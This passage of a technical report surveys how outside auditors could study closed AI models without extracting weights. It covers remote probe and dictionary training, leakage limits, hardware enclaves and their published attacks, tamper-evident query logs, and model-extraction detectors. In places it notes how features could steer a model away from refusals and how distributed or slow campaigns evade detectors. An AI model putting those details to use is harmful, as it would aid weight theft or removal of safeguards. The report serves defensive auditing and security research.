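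For exploratory research, automatic release rules have a clear advantage over human review. Once somebody has audited a function that returns, for example, rounded probe scores at fixed depths for at least 1,000 varied prompts, a researcher can call it as often as the budget allows and get an answer in seconds. Reviewers then need to read only the requests that no approved function covers, but these tend to include the most interesting exploratory questions. Bing and colleagues suggest letting researchers submit their own release functions with a formal proof that they obey the rules, which software would check without a reviewer. Few interpretability researchers could write such a proof today, and for many useful summaries, such as a description of one activation vector, the rule that the function would have to obey doesn't exist yet.

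## Training probes and sparse dictionaries without exporting activations

An approved release function can be an entire training job. The 500 million activation vectors used to train a sparse dictionary, about 10 TB in the earlier example, are far too many for a developer to hand over. The researcher needs only the finished dictionary, or just the results obtained with it, and the host can produce either while keeping every activation on its own machines.

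### The remote training loop

The researcher picks the text, which can be a public collection, their own prompts or a set that the host holds. They also pick settings such as the layer, the number of features (the directions in the dictionary), how many features may be active at once and how much text to use.

The host runs the text through the model and puts the activations from the chosen layer into a buffer next to it. The training job takes a shuffled batch from the buffer and passes each activation vector x through two steps:

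f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder produces f, a list with one entry per feature, and σ sets weak entries to zero. The decoder uses the few remaining features to compute x̂, an approximation of x. The job adjusts the tables W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec to bring x̂ closer to x, then moves on to the next batch. The host overwrites the buffer with new activations during training, so only the dictionary remains at the end. Training a probe works the same way, except that the researcher also supplies a label for each text.

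Storing the activations would take less compute if the host wanted to train many dictionaries, because the model would have to process the text only once. For Gemma Scope, a set of open dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 TB) of activations to disk. Attackers would have reason to steal a similar store of a closed model's activations, since they could use it to recover the original text.

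The host also returns measurements of quality. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used two main ones. One is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The other is how much worse the model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Both are averages over about two million tokens, so returning them leaks very little. The replacement test needs the model itself, so a researcher with only the dictionary could not run it.

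Small choices about which data to include can distort these scores. A few tokens, often at the start of a text, produce enormous activations, and dictionary makers usually leave some of them out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the makers of Qwen Scope, another open release, filtered out large activations without specifying the threshold, so the paper had to test those dictionaries with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. A remote host should therefore report its filtering rule and the share of tokens it removed, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a good dictionary from one with a favourable test set.

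The host should run its own training code and accept only settings from the researcher. A researcher's code could hide stolen weights in a large dictionary, and nobody could find them among billions of learned numbers. Under this rule, researchers can't try new training methods on the closed model, but they can still develop them on open models. McDougall and colleagues also say they are less excited about research into new dictionary designs than about using dictionaries on real problems.

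### What tools and releases exist

Existing tools each cover part of this loop. lmprobe fits probes to Llama-3.1-70B on the remote service NDIF in a few lines of code. Its documentation suggests extracting the activations remotely and then working with saved copies, which is convenient for an open model but is what the host of a closed model has to prevent. The documentation also warns that the remote mode is not fully tested. NNsight can train the probe on the server instead, but it would still need a rule that only the result may leave the server.

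Baseten's *training client* is a commercial example of another part of this approach. The customer's program requests one training step at a time, and the company's servers do the computing and save the results. The service trains adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, rather than probes or dictionaries, but a dictionary trainer could accept requests in the same way.

The amount of text used to train sparse dictionaries varies widely. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 210,000 activation vectors from Pythia-70M, a very small model, and one graphics processor extracted them in about 40 seconds. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained its selected dictionaries for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model on about 50 million tokens, after using 500 million to fit a rescaling of the activations. The same paper reports that Gemma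 Scope used 4 billion tokens to train a dictionary with 16,000 features and 16 billion to train one with a million.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training a related kind of dictionary for a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four passes over 10 billion tokens on 32 high-end processors. The error fell little after about 4,000 steps. If each batch contained 4,096 activation vectors, those steps used about 16 million vectors, which suggests that a host could stop some jobs far earlier.

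Gemma Scope 2 is among the most complete open releases of sparse dictionaries. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Most layers have dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers per model also have one with a million. Google DeepMind used its own tool, Mishax, to read the activations. The company estimated that the first Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. A developer is unlikely to spend a similar share on one outside request, but training dictionaries for a single layer takes much less computing than training a full set, and many teams can share the result.

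For the chat versions of the models, McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionaries for the base versions and trained them a little further on conversations, using prompts from public collections and replies written by the models. A host could likewise train one general dictionary and let each researcher adapt it with their own prompts.

Developers have also trained dictionaries on closed models. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Training at this scale is therefore feasible for a developer, but both projects were internal, and there seems to be no published case of an outside team choosing the text and settings for a closed model's dictionary.

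The developer has an advantage over outside researchers because it has the model's training text. McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training text. An outsider can't obtain that for a closed model, and in the auditing game described earlier, a dictionary whose training data lacked the relevant documents failed to help the auditing agents. In a remote loop, the host could add private training text to the researcher's mix without showing it to anyone.

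### What leaves with a probe or a dictionary

A linear probe on a model of width d has d + 1 numbers, made up of d weights and one offset. A dictionary with m features has about 2dm numbers, because its encoder and decoder have d × m each and its offsets and thresholds add very little. The table uses the earlier example model, which has a width of 10,000, 60 layers, and weights that compress to 144 GB.

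| Object | Numbers | Size at 16 bits each | Compared with the compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at one layer | 10,001 | 20 kB | Negligible |
| Probes at all 60 layers | about 600,000 | 1.2 MB | Negligible |
| Dictionary with 16,384 features | 3.3×10^8 | 0.66 GB | 0.5% |
| Dictionary with a million features | 2×10^10 | 40 GB | 28% |
| A million features at all 60 layers | 1.2×10^12 | 2.4 TB | 17 times as large |
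| The 500 million vectors behind one dictionary | 5×10^12 | 10 TB | 69 times as large |

Training on the host therefore cuts the outgoing data for a large dictionary 250-fold, to 40 GB, but that is still too much for the bit ceiling to give much assurance. If the developer allowed 10 GB to leave over the life of the model, one such dictionary would be four times the limit. A probe is about as large as a single activation vector, so half a million probes would fit within the limit.

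These sizes are upper limits on how much information leaks, and the actual amount depends on what the numbers represent. Each column of the decoder is a direction in the model's activation space, and the number of entries in it reveals the model's width. The columns show which concepts the model separates, which ones it places close together and roughly which part of the space its activations occupy. They don't show how the model computes those activations, so someone who steals the dictionary still can't run the model.

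An honest researcher can't do much with the exported dictionary either. The encoder needs activations as input, and only the host can supply them for a new text. The dictionary won't work on an open model's activations, because directions differ between models. The researcher could still compare the directions with each other, but the host could do that on request.

The dictionary reveals more when combined with other access. Suppose a researcher has the decoder and the host returns the 100 active features for a token, each with a 20-bit index and a 16-bit strength. The researcher can multiply the decoder's columns by these strengths and add the results to get an approximate copy of the activation vector from 3,600 bits instead of 160,000. The host should account for this 44-fold compression when it limits feature lists. Somebody who can edit activations could also use the columns to steer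 the model, including away from refusing harmful requests.

A host that wants to export a dictionary anyway could first apply the same secret rotation to every direction. This would preserve the angles between features, so researchers could still study how the features relate, but the columns would no longer match activations or weight tables obtained elsewhere. Anyone with enough matching pairs of rotated and unrotated vectors could undo the rotation, so the protection works only if the unrotated vectors stay with the host.

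Transcoders are riskier to export than ordinary dictionaries because a transcoder learns to reproduce the calculation of one part of a layer, the MLP, which processes each token separately. Exporting one therefore gives away an approximate working copy of that part. Some of Gemma Scope 2's transcoders also include a full table that copies the linear portion of the calculation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially the model's own neurons, in which case the export would contain approximate rows of the secret weight tables. A set of transcoders for all layers would not be a complete model, because it would lack the attention parts, which combine information across tokens. But a developer still has good reason to treat a transcoder as a partial copy of the weights.

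Adding noise during training could protect the text, though it would not hide the weights. There seem to be no published tests of this on sparse dictionaries for language models, and it looks impractical for large ones. Differentially private training (DP-SGD) adds noise to the gradient of every trained parameter. If the noise's standard deviation equals the limit on one example's gradient and the batch has 4,096 examples, the total noise for a probe is about 2% as long as the strongest possible signal. For a dictionary with 2×10^10 parameters, it is about 35 times as long. With 10 million examples per batch, the dictionary's noise falls to 1.4% of the strongest possible signal, but 500 million activations then allow only 50 training steps, unless the host passes over them repeatedly and uses more of the privacy budget. A smaller dictionary would have less total noise.

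### Labelling features without private text

The features in a new dictionary have no names. Researchers normally name them by looking at the examples that activate each feature most strongly, but the host can't show those examples if they come from customers' conversations or the developer's training data. The host can work around this in several ways.

The host can apply the dictionary to texts the researcher supplied and return only the positions where each feature is most active. A position among 500 million tokens takes 29 bits, so 20 examples for each of a million features add up to about 73 MB. No private text leaves the host. But the researcher can't label a feature that never activates on the supplied texts, and features for unusual behaviours may be among these. A label can also be too narrow if the feature responds to a broader range of text than the researcher included.

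The host can release only a machine-written label for each feature and a score for that label. McDougall and colleagues tested how interpretable their features were with a method that could run entirely on the host. A language model reads some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, then writes an explanation, which serves as the label. A model then receives the explanation and a shuffled list of texts, and tries to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right.

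The labels can repeat private details, so the host has to use a fixed labelling prompt and screen the results. A high score shows only that the label predicts the feature on texts like those in the test, and the feature may behave differently on the texts an auditor cares about. A separate open model is a better choice for labelling than the closed model, because otherwise the auditor relies on the model under investigation to describe itself.

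**The dictionary can stay hosted.** Neuronpedia's interactive demo of Gemma Scope lets visitors explore features without downloading anything, and a host could build the same thing for a closed model. The researcher types a sentence and sees which features become active, or steers the model with a feature chosen by number. Unlike the other options, this lets a researcher who doubts the label "mentions of exams" write 50 sentences to test it. But each test uses up part of the query budget, and the work can't continue if the developer switches the service off.

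| Option | What leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own texts | Positions in a known collection | Misses features that those texts don't activate |
| Machine-written labels | A short description and a score per feature | Wrong labels are hard to notice; private details may slip through |
| Hosted dictionary | Active features for texts the researcher submits | Depends on the developer keeping it available |

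Feature labels and a hosted dictionary work well together. The labels let a researcher search a million features in seconds, and the dictionary lets them check the few that matter. If the host limits the number of features per answer and never exports the decoder, little information leaks.

### Rules for models trained on health records

Secure health-data environments have faced a similar question for several years. When a researcher trains a model on patients' records inside the environment and asks to take it out, the output checkers have to decide how to check it.

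Ordinary regressions pass output checks easily. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that checkers class regression coefficients as "safe statistics" because in practice they don't reveal individual records, and adding one person changes every coefficient. The exception is a regression on one or two yes-or-no variables, which is equivalent to a table of averages.

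A linear probe is a kind of regression, but the argument carries over poorly. Health regressions usually have many more people than coefficients, while a probe trained on 200 prompts at width 10,000 has 50 times as many coefficients as prompts. The AI researcher can also write the prompts. If a probe is the difference between the average activations of two groups, and each group has one prompt, the probe is exactly the difference between two activation vectors. So a host should require many varied prompts before it treats a probe as safe.

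Ritchie and colleagues note that researchers in these environments can already see the data, so they gain little by hiding it in a regression. Users who send in code without seeing the data do have a motive to hide it in their results, at least in theory, as would anyone who wants a closed model's weights. Ritchie and colleagues consider hidden data a more serious threat with machine-learning models than with ordinary statistics, because a file with millions of parameters has more room to hide things and is too large to check by hand. They have no established method for detecting it, which is another argument for running only the host's own training code.

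GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from a UK research project, distinguishes two ways to protect the data. With identity controls, staff make sure the model is anonymous before releasing it. With query controls, staff keep the model and only let users query it, which also lets the service watch for suspicious requests. A hosted dictionary is a form of query control.

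The *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) sorts models by what they contain when they leave the environment. For kinds that store training records in the model itself, the guide recommends anonymising the training data and removing stored records where possible, or allowing only controlled queries by trusted users. For other kinds, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

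*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) provides software for use before and after training. Before training, the software warns researchers about risky settings, using limits that the environment's staff keep in a file researchers can't edit. After training, it attacks the model, for example by testing whether an attacker could tell which people were in the training data. One of its tests assumes an attacker with far more information than anyone outside would have, because staff can't control which attacks people invent after release.

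Several institutions have written procedures for this. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment uses the software under its *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), and its checkers can release a model, ask for changes or refuse. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from the University of Dundee, tells researchers to discuss their model at the start of a project and warns that release is not guaranteed. HIC attacks each model with full access to its parameters. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, proposes 28 statements, each assigned to a role, and sorts projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do.

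Much of this would transfer to dictionaries trained on private conversations. The host could hold out some conversations and check whether the dictionary reconstructs the training ones noticeably better than the held-out ones, a sign of memorisation. It could also borrow the rule against small counts and delete every feature that is active for fewer than, say, 100 customers, because a feature that responds only to one customer's messages is close to a stored record. The drawback is that this would remove rare features, and McDougall and colleagues found that less frequently active features tend to be easier to interpret.

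The health rules protect training records, so they include no test for leaks of the model's weights, the secret that matters most to a developer. A rough equivalent for the weights would be to give two teams query access to an open model, give one of them the model's transcoders as well, and measure how much better that team's copy of the model is than the other's.

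## Tests of hardware enclaves that hold the weights

Training a dictionary on the host keeps the activations on the host's machines, but whoever runs those machines can normally read everything in their memory. A developer hosting the job could read a researcher's unpublished test prompts. If a cloud company or the researcher's own institution hosts it, staff there could copy the weights. Hardware enclaves are meant to prevent both kinds of access.

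### From the chip's secret to the release of the weights

An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can then run a test together.

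When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory, so an operator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.

The processor also measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip then produces the attestation, a signed report containing these measurements and a public key that the enclave has just generated. Each party can use this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave. A random number from the party requesting the report proves that the report is new.

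A measurement identifies the software but not what it does. To check that, the parties need reproducible builds, in which the software's makers publish the source code and compile it so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file and therefore an identical measurement. A party that can't repeat the build can rely on someone who has, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to reveal that the software was substituted.

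Each party then compares the signed measurements with the ones it expects and sends its secrets only if they all match. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a version that keeps the weights encrypted in ordinary storage. A key service, itself running in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to software that has passed the check.

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's confidential mode does this for its H100 and H200 (Hopper) chips and its newer B200 and B300 (Blackwell) chips. The GPU produces its own attestation and exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor.

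Asad and colleagues state that this mode also encrypts the GPU's own memory, but Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, report that GPU memory holds unencrypted data behind access controls. On Hopper, the links between GPUs also carry unencrypted data, and NVIDIA isolates the whole group of GPUs instead. Blackwell encrypts those links.

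Researchers cannot use some ordinary tools inside an enclave. Trask and colleagues explain that the operating system has to run without remote login, a keyboard or a screen. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference notes that the hardware disables breakpoints and traces. Researchers therefore have to debug on another machine.

### Who the parties still have to trust

| Party | What it could do if dishonest or careless |
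|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Vouch for a false key, or ship faulty closed firmware |
| Company that houses the machine | Attach equipment to the hardware |
| Authors of the software in the enclave | Leave a way for data to get out |
| Attestation service, if the parties use one | Approve the wrong measurement |
| Party that launched the enclave | Switch it off |

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware from source. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim.

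Asad and colleagues explicitly assume that the cloud company may be untrustworthy in running the virtual machine software but will not physically tamper with the hardware. This assumption is awkward because in most clouds the same company controls both.

The evaluator may also have to trust the developer. In the enclave test of Gemini, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. The privacy of the evaluators' prompts therefore depended partly on trust in Google.

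Yin and Wang found that a customer renting some of the GPUs in a shared B300 machine can't verify the software that controls the switches between them.

### What an enclave does not hide

An enclave hides data from the machine's operator and can hide each party's secrets from the other, but it does not limit what the approved outputs reveal. Asad and colleagues list repeated querying to copy a model among the problems "outside the scope of hardware-level protections".

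If the parties approve a program that returns 500 million activation vectors for a sparse dictionary, the enclave will encrypt the vectors in memory, prove that the approved program produced them, and send all 10 TB to the researcher over a secure connection, and every check will pass. A program that returns 60 rounded probe scores would leak very little, with or without an enclave.

How much an enclave adds therefore depends on who hosts the model. If the developer hosts it, the enclave does not protect the weights from the developer's own staff, because the company already holds them. It still lets the researcher keep prompts and grading code private and check which program ran. If a cloud company or the researcher's institution runs the machine, the enclave also protects the weights.

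Attestation can also show that a particular file of weights was loaded. For it to show that customers get the same model, the developer must also serve customers from enclaves and let outsiders compare the measurements.

Enclaves make output controls easier to trust. If the software that rounds results and counts outgoing data runs inside the enclave, the attestation includes its measurement. The developer can then rely on the limits even when someone else runs the machine, and the researcher can confirm that no hidden code copies the prompts.

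### What ordinary inference costs

McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, put the usual overhead of confidential inference at about 5–7% in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). Other measurements range from almost no overhead to more than double the delay.

| Source | Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, no access to internals | 6.7% |
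| Asad and Grunseid | Text generation on B200s, adapted software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Text generation on one B200, commands sent one by one | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | Text generation on a B300, adapted software | about 1% |
| Verma and Drean | Text generation on eight B300s, unadapted software | 49% with 32 requests at once, 118% with one |
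| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning on eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% |
| Yin and Wang | Text generation on a B300 | 1% at a capped load, 13–27% in heavier tests |

Some of these figures measure lost throughput and others measure added delay, so they are not strictly comparable. All three groups come from companies that build confidential-computing products. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, changed only the confidential settings between paired runs on the same machine. They assumed that the security guarantee holds and did not measure the time for attestation or start-up. Most of Yin and Wang's headline numbers come from single runs.

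The groups agree that the slowdown comes from communication between the main processor and the GPU, where each message has to pass through an encrypted staging area. Sending one command to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal on a B300.

A busy machine spreads this fixed overhead over more arithmetic. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200 that the penalty falls as batches and inputs grow. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recommends measuring the overhead separately for each model. Newer hardware can encrypt the traffic between processor and GPU directly, which should remove much of the overhead, but according to *EnclaveX*, NVIDIA doesn't support this yet.

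### Why reading activations costs more

Generating one token takes hundreds of commands. Instead of sending these one by one, software normally records the whole sequence on the GPU and replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid simulated a generation step with about 181 commands. With recording, confidential mode made the step 4% slower. Without recording, confidential mode made it take 2.41 times as long. At 12 extra microseconds each, which Asad and Grunseid treat as a minimum, the 181 commands account for about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds that confidential mode added without recording.

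Reading activations usually breaks this recording. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200s in Tinfoil's enclaves. The team read its activations with vllm-lens, a library from the UK AI Security Institute. The library attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy activations as each layer runs. Replaying a recording skips that Python code, so the model has to run step by step, with far more encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU.

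McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode had an overhead of 33–38%. They give 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3% figure seems to come from a second model, which they don't name. These figures come from Tinfoil's account of Pour Demain's experiment, and Tinfoil sells the platform.

The timings, which also seem to be for the unnamed model, show the effect of the hooks separately from the effect of running step by step.

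| Set-up | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Added by confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Step by step, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Step by step, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Step-by-step execution accounts for nearly all of the extra penalty, and the hooks add a few points at most. Even in normal mode, the step-by-step run with hooks was 3.5 times slower than the recorded run, so the tool slows researchers down more than the enclave does. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the hooked layers step by step and recording the rest, but nobody had built this into vllm-lens when they wrote.

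The slowdown hardly matters for a small study. A 20-minute probing job on 200 prompts would take about 27 minutes. Moving activations off the GPU to train a sparse dictionary is also slower. Yin and Wang measured transfers from a B300 to the main processor at 57 GB per second in normal mode and 12 in confidential mode. At those speeds, moving 10 TB of activations would take about 14 minutes instead of 3, a small part of a job that has to run 500 million tokens through a large model. The host could also train the dictionary on the GPUs and avoid most of the transfer.

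### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers published several attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026. Most of those below need physical access to the machine, but two don't.

| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves, including some attestation keys from fully updated machines |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, with a low-cost device; older DDR4 memory | Secrets from enclave memory |
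| WireTap (2025) | Physical; older DDR4 memory | Broke the server version of Intel's earlier SGX enclaves |
| AMD microcode flaw (2025) | Software | Let attackers load malicious low-level code on chips that run AMD enclaves |
| Attack on AMD EPYC Milan (2026) | Software | The root secret behind a chip's attestations |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a shared weakness. Current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so patterns in the encrypted data can reveal secrets. Fixing this requires new hardware. Intel's enclaves for personal computers resisted such attacks because their encryption varied with every write.

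TEE.fail matters most for closed models because it also defeats NVIDIA's attestation, which relies on the main processor. Its discoverers say that stolen keys let attackers run AI workloads without any enclave protection (The Hacker News, 2025). A developer that sends its weights to any machine with a valid attestation could therefore send them to an unprotected one. The attack didn't have to read the GPU's memory.

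Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. The design in *C8s* also does not cover physical attacks, so the developer has to judge who can physically reach the machine.

| Who houses the machine | What a physical attack could expose |
|---|---|
| Developer | The researcher's prompts and grading code |
| Researcher's institution | The weights |
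| Independent cloud company | Both parties' secrets |

Weights are most exposed when the enclave is in a researcher's own server room, where someone with a $1,000 device could attack the hardware undisturbed. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and proposes that both the chip manufacturer and the organisation that owns the machines vouch for them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead proposes a way to prove which data centre an enclave is running in. Either check would help against a stolen key, because proof that a chip is genuine would no longer be enough on its own.

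Guards don't help against software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Trask and colleagues rely on the signing key to reveal the firmware version, so that a verifier can reject outdated machines. Someone who holds the root secret could probably compute the key for any version, and a compromised machine could then pass as an updated one. The safest response is to refuse Milan processors.

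The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists the February 2025 flaw in its timeline of enclave vulnerabilities, along with HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through patterns in encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues say current enclaves also don't fully prevent attacks that exploit timing and shared processor caches.

### The ICML 2026 proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes running the model in an enclave and controlling what leaves it. A standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives evaluators signals about the model's internals without exposing the raw weights. All output passes through a governed egress pipeline, which limits how much an evaluator could extract. The proposal includes a formal threat model and three deployment layouts that distribute trust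 differently, so that more developers might agree to take part.

The proposal calls the confidential-computing hardware and software "production-ready". It describes the measurement layer as a concrete design that still needs to be implemented and empirically validated, and recommends a limited pilot facility. The egress limits therefore have no published test results yet.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated enclaves for evaluation as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It called their resistance to determined attackers unclear and suggested that new chips might be needed. The TEE.fail attack was published a few months later. The hardware looks fast enough to run evaluations, but its security still depends on who controls the building it is in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap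 between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

Pour Demain has tested part of a similar design in an enclave experiment, which demonstrated activation hooks and a layer of access controls. Its white paper proposes four kinds of limited internal access: reading activations, steering, input gradients and expert routing. Many large models split parts of each layer into small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Expert routing is the record of which experts each token is sent to.

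These four kinds of access differ greatly in how much data they release. The table uses the earlier example model, which has 60 layers, a width of 10,000 and weights that compress to 144 GB. It assumes prompts and replies of 500 tokens, and that the model picks 8 of 256 experts at each layer.

| Access | Data per request | Requests needed to reach 144 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer | 10 MB | 14,400 |
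| Input gradient | 10 MB | 14,400 |
| Expert routing at all layers | 240 kB | 600,000 |
| Steered reply | about 1 kB | about 136 million |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker would probably need many more requests. But a single expert-routing record would reveal the number of layers and suggest how many experts the model has.

The interface also has to set which points in the model researchers can read, because the values entering and leaving a single multiplication reveal the weights used in it. The attestation should cover the list of readable points.

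The pipeline also has to count how much data it has released. An enclave loses its memory key when it stops, so the count must be stored outside the enclave's memory. If the operator could restore an old copy of the count, a researcher working with the operator would get a new allowance after every restart. A developer could prevent this by keeping the count on its own servers and having the enclave check it before each release. The count would show the developer how much an evaluator had requested, but not the prompts.

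## Records of query logging and the detection of extraction

An auditor needs a log of every job to work out later what data were released and whether two accounts were collecting parts of the same thing. A running count of released data doesn't show either.

### What the log should record

| Entry | Contents | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Account, team, institution, and whoever approved the job | Whether several accounts belong to one party |
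| What ran | Hash of the code, and the model version | Whether the job is the one the reviewers approved |
| Where | Layer, and the exact point within it that the job read or changed | Whether the readings surround a single weight table |
| Inputs | The prompts, or a hash of each | Near-identical prompts, a sign of differencing |
| What left | Number of values, their precision and the total in bits | Leakage so far, for the account and for the model |

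Two accounts could split the work of extracting a model's final weight matrix, with one reading the activations that enter the last step and the other reading the logits it produces. An auditor can notice this only if the log records exactly where in the model each account read.

The log should hold the size of each answer and a hash of it, but not the answer itself, because a copy of everything researchers had ever exported would be worth stealing. The host can treat prompts the same way. If a dispute arises, the researcher produces the prompt and anyone can check it against the hash. Somebody could guess a short prompt and hash the guess, so the researcher should add a secret random number to the prompt before it is hashed. Two prompts that differ by one word have unrelated hashes, so the host's software has to measure how similar the prompts are while it still has them, and log the result.

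Both sides have reasons to doubt a log that the other side could edit. A common solution is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before:

h(n) = hash(record n, h(n−1)).

In a hash-chained log, changing an old record changes every later hash. A researcher who keeps a copy of the latest hash, typically 32 bytes, can prove that the developer has rewritten an earlier entry. If the researcher also signs each request and the host signs each entry, neither can later deny what they signed.

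A hash chain can't reveal a job that nobody recorded, and a dishonest host could keep two chains and show a different one to each party. Publishing the latest hash makes a second chain much harder to hide and, unlike publishing a full log as OpenSAFELY does, reveals nothing about an evaluator's tests. To prevent missing entries, the host can run the logging software in an enclave that releases an answer only after writing the log entry.

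### How detectors look for extraction

The oldest approach looks for unusual inputs. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019 to protect image classifiers, measured the distances between an account's queries and raised an alarm when those distances did not follow a normal distribution. Other detectors estimate coverage, or how much of the model's input space an account has explored. Someone copying a model queries it across a much wider range than an ordinary customer, who asks about a few subjects.

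A host can also add up the information leaked to each account and investigate when the total gets large. This doesn't require guessing the user's intentions, but it can flag a busy honest team as well as a thief, and a thief can stay under the limit by splitting the work among several accounts. Hosts therefore also look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or network addresses, or similar query timing or wording.

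Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested earlier detectors on text queries to language models, following the original methods where they could.

| Detector | Honest users flagged | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar queries | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| The coverage score from a defence called CAP | 1.9% | 21.4% |

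PRADA flagged honest users slightly more often than attackers. The comparison is a little unfair to CAP, which was designed to alter answers rather than flag users.

Liu and colleagues' own detector examines a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or many. It converts each query into a vector and compares the window X with a sample Y of past honest queries, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

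MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here k is a similarity score that is high when two vectors are close. If the window and the sample come from the same distribution, the result is about zero. The host sets the threshold by comparing honest samples with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

The detector flagged 0.3% of windows of honest queries and every window made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were hostile, and 59% when 5% were. It did badly on small windows, catching only 1.2% of 100-query windows in which 5% of the queries were hostile, so a research account that runs 200 prompts and stops would give it little data. The sample of past queries also has to be clean. When 5% of it came from attackers, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

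### Detection across groups of accounts

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, did not reproduce the 0.3% figure on real traffic. A similar MMD test, run on a public log of real ChatGPT conversations and set to give false alarms 1% of the time, gave them 11.6% of the time and caught 60% of simulated campaigns built from mathematics questions. Liu and colleagues had drawn their honest windows from the same collections as their reference sample, whereas real users' interests change from week to week. Khilar also points out that windows from the same week are not independent tests, so 960 windows without a false alarm, if they come from 24 weeks, show only that the true rate is below about 12%.

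Khilar simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts each sent as many queries as a typical user. Detectors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. Another detector looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. On 17 later weeks not used to design it, this detector caught every campaign built from a standard training dataset, with false alarms in up to 1.9% of tests. When the attackers mixed in ordinary questions, it caught between 50% and 96% of campaigns, depending on the test, while two related detectors caught none.

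The detector has serious weaknesses:

- When a campaign grew slowly over the weeks that set the threshold, detection fell from 98% to 32%.
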